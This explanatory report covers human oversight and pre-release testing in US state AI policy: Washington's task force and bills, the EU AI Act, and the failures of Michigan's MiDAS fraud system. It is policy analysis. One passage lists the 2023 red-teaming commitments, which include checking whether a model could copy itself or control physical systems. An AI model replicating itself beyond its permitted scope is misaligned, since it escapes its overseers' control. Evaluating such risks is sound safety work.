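# Human oversight and security testing before release in US state AI regulation

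## What the two requirements mean and what a state can do

Human oversight and testing before release are two safeguards that lawmakers often propose for artificial intelligence. Human oversight means that people watch an AI system's work and can correct, override or stop it. Testing before release means checking a system for dangerous faults before the public can use it. In March 2024, when the United States had no binding federal rules on AI, Washington State created a task force and told it to propose guidelines on both. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) called for guidelines that would help AI systems "retain appropriate human agency and oversight" and have high-risk systems undergo "internal and external security testing" before public release.

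Those clauses did not bind any company. Other states have gone further, some with bills and some with laws in force. Guidelines and bills are not binding, and a statute binds companies only once it takes effect. All of these texts use much the same terms, several of which have more than one meaning.

### Human agency and human oversight

European guidelines paired "agency" with "oversight" five years before Washington's statute. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which list seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight." The Commission welcomed the guidelines in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication to the European Parliament, and noted that they created no new legal obligations. Washington's legislators used almost the same words without naming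 the European text.

Human agency is the ability of people, both those who run a system and those it affects, to make their own informed decisions. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency* entry ties it to practical matters, such as whether a person can get an explanation and has some way to appeal. If a bank officer checks every score from a credit model but applicants never learn that a model scored them, the bank has human oversight but the applicants have little agency. Conversely, a patient who may refuse an AI reading of her scan keeps her agency even if nobody at the hospital monitors the software.

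The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a working definition of oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under that definition, at least one person must monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the decisions rather than being a formality. Meaningful human review of a single decision requires a reviewer with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

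### Approval, monitoring and appeal

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers and lawyers call having a human in the loop. The Commission said in its 2019 communication that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable." A formal power to approve decisions can also have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were authorized to override it, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of clear guidelines kept them from doing so effectively, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

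Under the second arrangement, a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. One person can oversee many decisions this way, but the oversight works only if that person notices trouble in time. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car, was watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, faulted the driver for being distracted and Uber for a design that did too little to make sure she was supervising.

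Review on appeal comes after the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to this review when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Appeals take little staff time for the deployer (the organization that uses the system on other people), because staff review only disputed cases. They also do more for human agency than a check the affected person never sees. But they come late, and they help only people who know they can ask. The EDPS points out that a system that picks out suspects for arrest and search can harm people before an officer's assessment leads to their release.

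Some lawyers would stop using the term "loop" altogether. In *The End of the Loop*, which is about the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the term helped people discuss simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. Placing a person in or on the loop offers some comfort that a human is accountable, but a legislator learns little from it about what that person can do.

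### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, deals with that question at length. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a developer (the Act's word is "provider") must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

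1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

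A stop button matters most for a system that acts continuously, such as a machine on a factory floor. For a hiring or credit tool, the fourth ability is the most important. Under a stricter rule in Article 14, the deployer of a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule where they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, in which a false match can lead to a person being detained.

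Under the Act, the developer builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Where appropriate, these should include operating limits that the system cannot override, according to *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

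In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), a compliance consultant, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot move its system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the output and the outcome if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Bauer also points out that the requirement is hard to enforce, because a regulator can check that a company assigned and trained someone but has no good way to check whether that person could catch and reverse a mistake.

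Even a capable overseer may have no reason to object. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS therefore lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff had the power to check the automated debt notices. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

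No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The start date moved to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as National Law Review reported. It is 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

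### Security testing, safety evaluation and bias audits

Washington's testing clause has a more recent source. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release." The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined that September. The findings that open Washington's statute mention the July commitments, and the testing clause closely follows their wording.

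Strictly, security testing means looking for ways someone could attack a system, steal it or turn it to harmful use. A safety evaluation measures whether the system can cause harm through its abilities, its errors or its own behavior. A bias audit compares how it treats different groups, for example whether a résumé screener rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The EDPS cites a symptom checker from the British company Babylon Health that failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, a fault that security testing would have missed because no attacker was involved.

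The White House used the term far more loosely. The full text of the promises, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), speaks of red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to make a system fail. The companies agreed to look at whether a model could:

- make it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities;
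- control physical systems;
- copy itself;
- produce bias and discrimination.

Most of that is safety evaluation, and the last item belongs to a bias audit. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft is security in the most literal sense, but it is a separate promise. A legislature that borrows the phrase "security testing" has to decide which of these activities it wants, because a company could satisfy the narrow reading with only a cybersecurity check.

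"Internal and external" refers to who does the testing. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* distinguishes red-teaming by a company's own dedicated staff from red-teaming by outsiders working with the company. It also describes automated red-teaming, in which AI models generate the attacks. Employees know the system well, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Outsiders are more independent and may bring expertise the company lacks, but they can test only what the company lets them access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. The July 2023 fact sheet promised only that independent experts would do part of the testing, without specifying who would choose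 them or how much access they would have.

Public release means making a system available outside the company, so a requirement to test before release does not apply while a developer uses a powerful new model only among its own staff. The 2023 red-teaming promise has the same limit, since it covers major public releases.

Testing and oversight also depend on each other. The European Commission wrote in 2019 that, all else being equal, a system needs more extensive testing when people can exercise less oversight over it. Organizations are tempted to test too little because a human will check the output. The EDPS describes this happening with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and in a number of cases got them dangerously wrong. Its makers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

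### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Most high-risk systems under the AI Act help make decisions about individuals. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists examples such as systems that assess whether someone can get a medical treatment, a job or a loan to buy an apartment. Any harm falls on one person at a time, but it can affect many people.

The company commitments of 2023 reflect a different worry, that a very capable model could contribute to a catastrophe. Where they mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Laws now usually call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier models" and define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

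A simple statistical program that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the European sense but poses no catastrophic risk. The two kinds of risk call for different safeguards. A rejected applicant benefits if a person can reconsider the case. When a user asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, nobody reviews the individual response, so much more depends on what testers found before release. Washington's clause applies a testing promise that companies had made about frontier models to "high-risk" systems, a term the statute does not define.

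### What a state can do

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that policy can restrict an activity or enable it, for instance through incentives. States can do both, and they have the most freedom when regulating their own agencies. A legislature or governor can require an official to make the final decision on a benefit claim, or forbid an agency to use an untested tool. States can also make testing or human override a condition of purchase, which binds only the vendors that choose to sell to them. In January 2024, for example, Washington's governor ordered the state's technology agency to issue guidelines on how public bodies buy and use generative AI.

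Duties on private companies reach further. By statute, a state can require a developer to test a model before release, or an employer to offer rejected applicants an appeal to a person, and can fine those that fail to comply. Federal law may displace, or "preempt", such a statute. Disclosure is a lighter duty that requires a company only to publish how it tests, or to tell people that an AI system took part in a decision about them. It still matters for human agency, because people cannot contest a decision if they do not know how it was made.

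Liability applies after harm occurs, when an injured person or the state's attorney general sues. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to test and supervise their systems in advance. A state can also reward testing without requiring it, by giving companies that tested their systems or followed a recognized standard a legal defense they can use in these lawsuits.

The AI Risk Management Framework is an obvious candidate for such a standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published it in January 2023. It is voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), and the July 2023 commitments list it as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt. The framework has four functions, which are govern (assign responsibility for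 AI risks), map (work out what a system does and whom it affects), measure (test the system) and manage (act on the results). NIST set no pass mark, so a company that follows every step must still judge for itself whether the system is safe enough to release.

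## Washington's 2024 statute and what became of its two clauses

Washington's task force finished its work on 1 July 2026. Over two years it made 11 recommendations to the legislature. None was a general rule on human oversight or a general requirement that outsiders test high-risk systems before release. Parts of both ideas appeared in recommendations for particular fields, a policy for state agencies and bills that have not passed.

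### The wording of the clauses

Section 2(4) of Washington's 2024 statute, ESSB 5838, lists 17 items that the task force's findings and recommendations "must include." Item (o) is a set of "proposed state guidelines" for developing, deploying and using AI systems. Its five parts cover human agency and oversight, security testing, data privacy, transparency for consumers, and accountability.

The statute defines artificial intelligence, generative artificial intelligence, machine learning and training data, but not "appropriate," the word on which the oversight clause depends. The clause could require a person to approve each decision, monitor the system or hear appeals, and the text includes no standard for choosing among these or for matching the amount of oversight to the harm an error could do. The statute also leaves "agency" undefined, so guidelines could have protected the caseworker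 who uses a system, the applicant it scores, or both.

Legislators left the meaning of "high-risk" to the task force. Under item (d), it was to identify high-risk uses of AI, "including those that may negatively affect safety or fundamental rights." The testing clause, however, is about systems before their release rather than uses. A company can test a résumé screener for its one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses when releasing it. The same model may write advertising copy or help a hospital rank patients.

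"External" is equally ambiguous. It could mean a consultant whom the developer hires and pays or a government laboratory that the developer cannot dismiss. The statute does not settle whether both would count, who would choose the tester or how much of the system the tester could examine. "Public release" is unclear for products that the public never uses. A vendor that sells a tenant-screening tool only to landlords has released it outside the company, though hardly to the public, and an agency that builds a tool for its own caseworkers may never release it at all.

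The biggest gap in the clause is that it does not require developers to act on test results. It requires only that high-risk systems "be subject to" testing, so a developer that found a serious fault would not have to delay the release, fix the fault or test again. The clause also sets no passing standard and does not specify who should receive the results.

### The task force

Bob Ferguson, then attorney general and now governor, had asked for the bill, and the attorney general's office ran the task force. Legislative leaders appointed four of the 19 members and the attorney general the other 15. The office's membership list includes people from Microsoft, Salesforce, the state labor council, the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, the retail and hospitality associations, a police department and the University of Washington. The attorney general's appointees had to have experience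 in technology policy, but the statute reserved no seat for a specialist in testing AI systems.

The members first met in July 2024. Changlin Li of the AI Safety Awareness Group in Seattle told them that two years was too long to wait for recommendations and that "we must think in months and weeks," according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. The first of three reports, the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), came out that December. Its only recommendation was to extend the state's law on fabricated sexual images of children to images in which the child is not identifiable. The report listed the guidelines in item (o) among the work still to do.

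### Human oversight in the interim report

Eight more recommendations followed in December 2025, in the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025). The first was that the legislature adopt, as guiding principles, the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from NIST's risk management framework. Under these, a system should be:

- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
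- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

Human agency and oversight are not on the list. The task force knew of frameworks that include them, because it cited the European guidelines of 2019 and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as closely aligned with NIST's principles. Its text on accountability calls for "clear responsibility and oversight," but the purpose is compliance with ethical and legal standards. A company could meet that requirement with a compliance department, without giving anyone the power to reverse an individual decision.

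The interim report makes more specific recommendations for three fields. In health insurance, only a licensed clinician should be able to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, though an AI system could approve a request without human review. Employers should not use AI as the sole basis for a consequential decision, and workers should get a summary of the data behind their evaluations and a simple way to appeal. Police officers who use AI to write or extensively modify a report should attest that they have checked it for inaccuracies.

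These proposals match the type of oversight to the setting. A clinician approves the decision before it takes effect, while a worker can challenge it afterward. The officer's attestation is the weakest of the three, since an officer can sign it without reading closely. The task force named automation bias as a risk in insurance reviews but set no minimum review time or test of whether reviewers catch errors.

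The same report notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no supervision, raise questions of accountability and "appropriate oversight." None of its recommendations addresses those questions.

### Testing and "high-risk" in the interim report

On the meaning of "high-risk," the task force did give an answer. It described high-risk systems as those that could significantly affect people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights, and asked regulators to consider four factors:

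1. the effect on fundamental rights, with particular attention to privacy, non-discrimination and access to critical services;
2. the severity of the harm if a decision is wrong or biased, such as financial loss, a lost opportunity or damage to health;
3. the vulnerability of the people affected, for example children, patients or marginalized groups;
4. the context and sector, with a focus on fields such as health care, criminal justice and recruitment.

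The factors have no weights or thresholds, so two regulators could classify the same tool differently. They also suit decisions about individuals much better than they suit frontier models, so the task force's definition is close to the European one.

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's main recommendation for these systems is that the legislature require developers and deployers to adopt a recognized governance framework, require them to disclose publicly how they manage risk, and consider whether some uses need further restrictions or a ban. Its examples of suitable frameworks are NIST's, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organization, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

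If the legislature had enacted all this, testing would probably have increased, since NIST's framework includes measuring how systems perform. But the recommendation doesn't mention outside testers or make release depend on test results, so a company could have chosen that framework, done all the measuring itself and released the system whatever it found. Companies would have had to tell the public how they look for risks and what they do about them, but not necessarily how their systems scored.

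The NIST principles do not fill the gap. Under "valid and reliable," developers and deployers should do "sufficient testing and monitoring," without specifying how much is sufficient or who should do it. Under the security principle, systems should prevent unauthorized use and recover quickly from outages, but the principle includes no test for either. The only firm proposal for an independent check is in health insurance, where outside auditors would examine the AI systems that insurers already use on requests for care.

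The task force's survey of recent legislation mentions two stronger approaches, California's 2025 law on frontier models and a US Senate bill under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems. The task force recommended neither for Washington.

### The votes and the final report

The closest vote on the eight interim recommendations was on police use of AI, which passed 11 to 3. The governance recommendation for high-risk systems passed with 13 members in favor, none opposed, two abstaining and four absent. The subcommittee that drafted it had co-chairs from Microsoft, Salesforce, the retail association and the ACLU, among others, which may help explain why the recommendation offers companies a choice of frameworks and leaves bans to the legislature.

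There was more conflict at the last meeting, on 24 April 2026. The details come from Citizen Portal, a website that uses AI to summarize public meetings, so they need some caution. According to Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), members voted on five proposals and rejected three of them:

- Employers would have had to give labor organizations six months' notice of consequential changes involving generative AI. This failed by 8 votes to 9, with one abstention.
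- Public employees would have gained stronger rights to bargain over the adoption of AI. This failed by 3 votes to 12.
- Guidance on data centers, with possible protections for electricity customers, failed by 6 votes to 10.

Labor representatives argued that workers needed the notice to protect themselves, and supporters pointed to payroll errors after recent rollouts of personnel software. Opponents objected to the cost and operational burden, and some thought the bargaining proposal could conflict with management's rights. The dispute was partly about human agency, because workers who learn of a system only after it has changed their pay or hours had no say in whether their employer would use it.

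The two proposals that passed became the only new recommendations in the final report of 1 July 2026 (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026). One is to create a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology. Members had preferred this to a full oversight agency, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* (2026). At the April vote, policy consultant Mary Joyce said the change was "watering down the power of that body." An advisory body can recommend that a developer test a system but cannot require it.

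The other recommendation is to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Independent testing came up only for this kind of product. Two weeks before the vote, the subcommittee had not yet decided what kinds of testing to require, Citizen Portal reported.

In *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*, Brewer (2026), a lobbyist for the insurance trade group PIA Washington, lists all 11 recommendations with their status. The list has no general oversight rule and no mandate for external testing. It also has no recommendation on how the state should buy and deploy AI, although the task force had promised one for the final report in its interim report, and its subcommittee on government and cybersecurity was preparing it in December 2025. That recommendation would have come closest to the "state guidelines" that item (o) asked for.

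### What became law

Legislators introduced bills on eight of the 11 recommendations and enacted four in whole or in part. Two of the four, on fabricated sexual images of children and on companion chatbots, came from the first and last reports. The table lists the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's vote totals for the eight interim recommendations and the outcomes Brewer reported in August 2026.

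| Interim recommendation | Yes–no–abstain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the NIST principles | 13–1–1 | No bill |
| Disclose training data and how developers process it | 14–1–2 | HB 1168 stalled |
| Governance frameworks and disclosure for high-risk AI | 13–0–2 | HB 2157 and SB 6284 stalled |
| Invest in science and technology education | 14–0–1 | No bill |
| Clinicians decide insurance denials | 15–0–1 | Law (SB 5395) |
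| Guidelines for AI at work | 13–0–2 | Legislators rejected an amendment to HB 1833 |
| Disclose police use of AI | 11–3–1 | Law in part (SB 6002), for license plate readers only |
| Grants for AI innovation | 14–0–1 | HB 1833 passed the House and died in the Senate |

Three proposals put a person in charge of a particular decision or document, but only the one on insurance became law. The police law covers only license plate readers, so it does not include the officer's attestation.

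Yuki Ishizuka, who represented the attorney general's office on the task force, told a panel in August 2026 that sector-specific bills passed because the harm to consumers was clearer, while broad governance bills are harder to connect to harm to people. GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) also described stronger technology industry opposition to the broad bills. Industry representatives had objected at task force meetings to rules on AI development that would add "procedural hoops." Companies also face higher legal fees when each state has different rules, and startup founders at the panel worried about the cost of compliance for firms with no legal staff.

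Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which favors regulation, replied that disclosure and consumer protection are standard in other industries and warned against exempting certain developers. Representative Mia Gregerson, who sponsored some of the broader bills, considers Washington "so behind" other states.

### House Bill 2157

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), the high-risk bill that got the most attention, shows what the task force's recommendation might look like as law. Its central duty was to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions" on matters such as parole, education, jobs, loans, health care, housing and insurance. It would have taken effect on 1 January 2027, but it died before a floor vote, as did SB 6284, Senator Marko Liias's bill on the same theme.

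Human oversight enters through the definitions, which work in three steps:

1. A system is high-risk only if its maker or user specifically intends it to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in one.
2. An AI output is a substantial factor only if it is the "principal basis" for the decision.
3. An output is the principal basis only if the deployer uses it without human review or involvement, or "without meaningful consideration by a human."

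Under the bill, a program that scores rental applicants is high-risk if the landlord plans to reject everyone below a cutoff automatically, and the landlord must complete an impact assessment before using it. The bill does not cover the program if the landlord plans to have an employee give each score meaningful consideration.

This gives companies a reason to involve people, but it also removes every other safeguard once they do, including the impact assessment and the notice to the applicant. The bill does not define "meaningful consideration," and the company would be the first to judge whether its own staff had given it. An overworked employee who accepts nearly every score could easily pass for a reviewer, much as Poland's employment advisers did.

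The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2667* (2026), which task force member Clyde Shavers introduced in January 2026, uses a different test. Under the bill, a system is a substantial factor if the deployer considers its output, the output is likely to alter the outcome, and the deployer gives it more weight than any other factor. Having a human reviewer would not by itself take a system out of scope. The bill would also have extended the task force by a year and repeated both clauses of item (o) word for word, but the task force ended on its original schedule.

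HB 2157 leaves testing mostly to companies. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must give deployers a summary of how it evaluated the system's performance and reduced the risk of discrimination. The deployer's impact assessment must list the metrics it used and analyze whether the system is valid and reliable. Neither has to hire an outsider or look for ways to attack the system, and a system that conforms to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is presumed to comply. If an assessment finds a risk of discrimination, the deployer must describe the risk and the steps it took "to the extent feasible." The bill does not prohibit deployment after a bad result, although using the system anyway might breach the duty of reasonable care.

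The exemptions are wide. They cover insurers that the state insurance commissioner supervises and health organizations under the federal medical privacy law. Banks subject to federal fair-lending law count as compliant. Chatbots that answer questions are also exempt if their terms of use prohibit discriminatory or unlawful content. This exemption would cover many products of the companies whose 2023 promises were the source of the testing clause.

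HB 2157 would have let anyone sue, but a court could only have ordered the company to stop the violation and pay legal costs. A company that fixed the problem within 45 days of discovering it would have had a defense. The law on companion chatbots, which did pass, is much tougher. According to Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor quoted by GeekWire, consumers can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and a plaintiff in a negligence case may need to show only that the company broke the chatbot law.

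### The policy for state agencies

Washington has gone further with its own agencies. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) of WaTech, the state's technology agency, is also called DATA-04. It dates from 11 December 2025 and cites the governor's January 2024 order on generative AI. The policy sets out what state agencies "must" do, so it is more than a guideline, though it is not a statute. It places no direct duties on private companies outside their dealings with those agencies.

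Under the policy, an agency must check whether an AI tool is high-risk whenever it conducts a security design review or a required risk assessment that involves the tool. A tool is high-risk if it creates a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before putting such a system into use, the agency itself must assess the system's specific risks and document the controls. A vendor of a high-risk generative system must certify that it has a governance program consistent with NIST's framework, but no outsider has to confirm the certification.

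Ten days earlier, the interim report had made the stronger claim that compliance with the framework was mandatory for any AI vendor doing business with the state. Its evidence was a WaTech guideline that expressed an "intention" to follow NIST's principles.

On oversight, WaTech requires every employee to take basic training within 60 days of starting and every year after that, and the training must cover automation bias. Staff must verify that content from AI tools is accurate. An agency that adopts a high-risk generative system must also plan to let people opt out of the system's decisions, or document why this would be an undue burden. It must consider whether people should have due process rights and "create process for human review if appropriate." As in the statute, "appropriate" is undefined, so each agency decides what it means.

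The rules on opting out and human review apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A statistical model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent could be high-risk under the policy and need a risk assessment, but the agency would not have to consider an appeal to a person.

### The draft liability bill for 2027

Brewer expects HB 2157 and SB 6284 to return in 2027, possibly under new leadership because HB 2157's sponsor, Cindy Ryu, has left the House to run for the Senate. Shavers is consulting interested groups on a draft that would instead amend the state's product liability statute to shield AI developers and deployers from lawsuits if they document risk testing and disclose known risks. Products likely to reach minors would also need age or content safeguards. The shield is rebuttable, so an injured person could overcome it with enough evidence.

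The draft would also create a "regulatory sandbox" at the state Commerce Department, where companies could test their systems for up to 18 months with relief from some regulatory requirements, in return for quarterly reports. Brewer expected a version of the bill in December 2026, when legislators begin filing bills for the next session.

The draft addresses the testing half of item (o) by rewarding companies that test and leaving the others exposed to ordinary lawsuits. How much testing it would produce depends on what counts as documentation. Brewer's description mentions no outside tester and no required result, so a company might qualify for the shield with records of a test its product did badly on, if it disclosed the risks.

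## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and New York's rule for state agencies

Washington's rules on human review do not cover fraud-detection software. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched such a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS could decide that a person had committed fraud and start collecting penalties before any employee looked at the case. The agency later overturned nearly 70% of the fraud findings it re-examined. New York enacted a law in 2024 that would have required human review and testing for a system like MiDAS, but repealed both requirements before they took effect.

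### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan automated its unemployment system after state auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency also depended on a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs among the goals for the replacement.

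Work on the software began in 2011 with the help of private contractors. The agency wanted it to "auto-adjudicate", or decide without staff, as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. An earlier ruling in the same dispute, the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), and an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describe how a fraud case proceeded:

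1. MiDAS searched records from employers, state agencies and the federal government for discrepancies, such as income that a claimant had not reported, and flagged them.
2. The flag triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, which went to the claimant's online account and did not explain the reason for the suspicion.
3. The software ran the case through logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. Certain answers produced a finding of fraud, and so did a failure to return the questionnaire.
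4. Collection followed automatically, including the seizure of tax refunds and deductions from wages.

One of the rules was plainly wrong because MiDAS found fraud whenever a claimant reported no income for any week of a quarter in which she had earned some. A cook who worked through January, lost her job and truthfully reported no income in March would fit that pattern. Claimants who no longer received benefits also had little reason to log in to their accounts, where they would have found the questionnaire.

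Michigan charged quadruple penalties for fraud, the highest in the country, so some people owed tens of thousands of dollars. The Ford School's explainer lists plaintiffs who lost their homes to foreclosure, had vehicles repossessed, or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease.

In the fully automated cases, no human took part in the fraud determination, according to the 2019 ruling. The judges were then deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so they took the claimants' account as true. But the trial judge, David Lawson, reached a similar view after seeing the evidence. He wrote that the state's older system had sent adequate notices, while MiDAS produced deficient ones "with much less (if any) human oversight," according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

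People could appeal to an administrative law judge, but the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by the local television station FOX 17 (2016). Some claimants took time off work for a hearing, only to learn that their case had been dismissed. In the fall of 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the software's findings, according to a second FOX 17 report (2016).

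State officials refused to explain why MiDAS had falsely accused so many people. Government Technology reported that they would neither confirm nor deny a fault in the transfer of data from the old mainframe, although appeal decisions and internal records pointed to problems with the data. Any tests the agency and its contractors ran before October 2013 did not prevent the use of a rule that treated ordinary part-time and interrupted work as fraud.

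### What the error rates count

The most often quoted figure for MiDAS is a 93% error rate, the share of its fraud findings that turned out to be wrong. The figure comes from the state's own review of fraud cases, made public in December 2016, and covers cases that the computer system decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). It does not measure the error rate across all unemployment claims or how much real fraud the software missed. Government Technology put the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more.

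Five months later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported a much lower figure in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency said it was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year and confirmed the rest. The Small Business Association of Michigan described the remaining cases as those with "some level of involvement" by MiDAS, a description that includes findings employees had also worked on.

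The gap between the 93% and 47.5% error rates suggests that human involvement helped, but does not prove it. Nobody assigned cases at random to staff or software, and the group with the lower rate may have contained more real fraud. Even the lower rate is terrible for a process that takes people's wages. If employees did work on many of the cases in that group, their involvement was far from meaningful human review.

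The nearly 70% figure comes from the end of the review, when the agency said it would refund $20.8 million. It lies between the other two, as expected if it combines both kinds of case. All three figures depend on the agency's judgment of its own past decisions.

A 2016 state audit found that judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. That figure covers only people who appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so it is not an error rate for the whole system.

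### The court cases

Claimants sued in both federal and state court. In the federal case, Cahoo, they sued agency officials and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, that had helped develop and introduce MiDAS. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the claimants proceed with their claim that the defendants had taken property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. Lawson later found "sufficient evidence" that FAST had contributed to the alleged violation, even though the agency was ultimately responsible. When a state buys software, a court may therefore look at the developer's conduct as well as the deployer's.

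In June 2023, a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticized Michigan's use of the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

The claimants got further in the state case. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution and state law offers no other adequate remedy. The court had never specifically held this before. About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That October, nine years after the launch, the state's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement, separate from the $20.8 million in refunds.

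### What review could have caught and what needed testing

A competent reviewer checking cases one at a time could have caught many of the false findings. An employee who phoned the cook's employer would have learned which weeks she had worked. An employee with authority to overrule the software could also have refused to treat an unopened questionnaire as proof of intent to deceive.

This would have taken a lot of staff time, which the agency was trying to save. Rushed reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which later experiments have measured. If managers had told employees to treat a failure to respond as fraud, the employees would have made the same mistake as the program.

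Damaged data is harder for a reviewer to notice. If the transfer from the mainframe corrupted a wage record, the reviewer would have seen the same wrong number that the software used. Comparing a sample of transferred records with the originals would have exposed the fault before launch. A trial with a few hundred claimants could have shown how many opened the questionnaire and understood it.

The most useful test would have been to run MiDAS on cases that staff had already investigated and count how often it flagged fraud where they had found none. That would have quickly exposed the problem with the quarterly income rule, which security testing in the strict sense would have missed.

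Adding people later did not fix the programming. A subsequent state audit covering 20 months found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and might have missed another $840 million, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. These errors favored the people accused, but the auditors said that the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly, which was also the source of the earlier errors.

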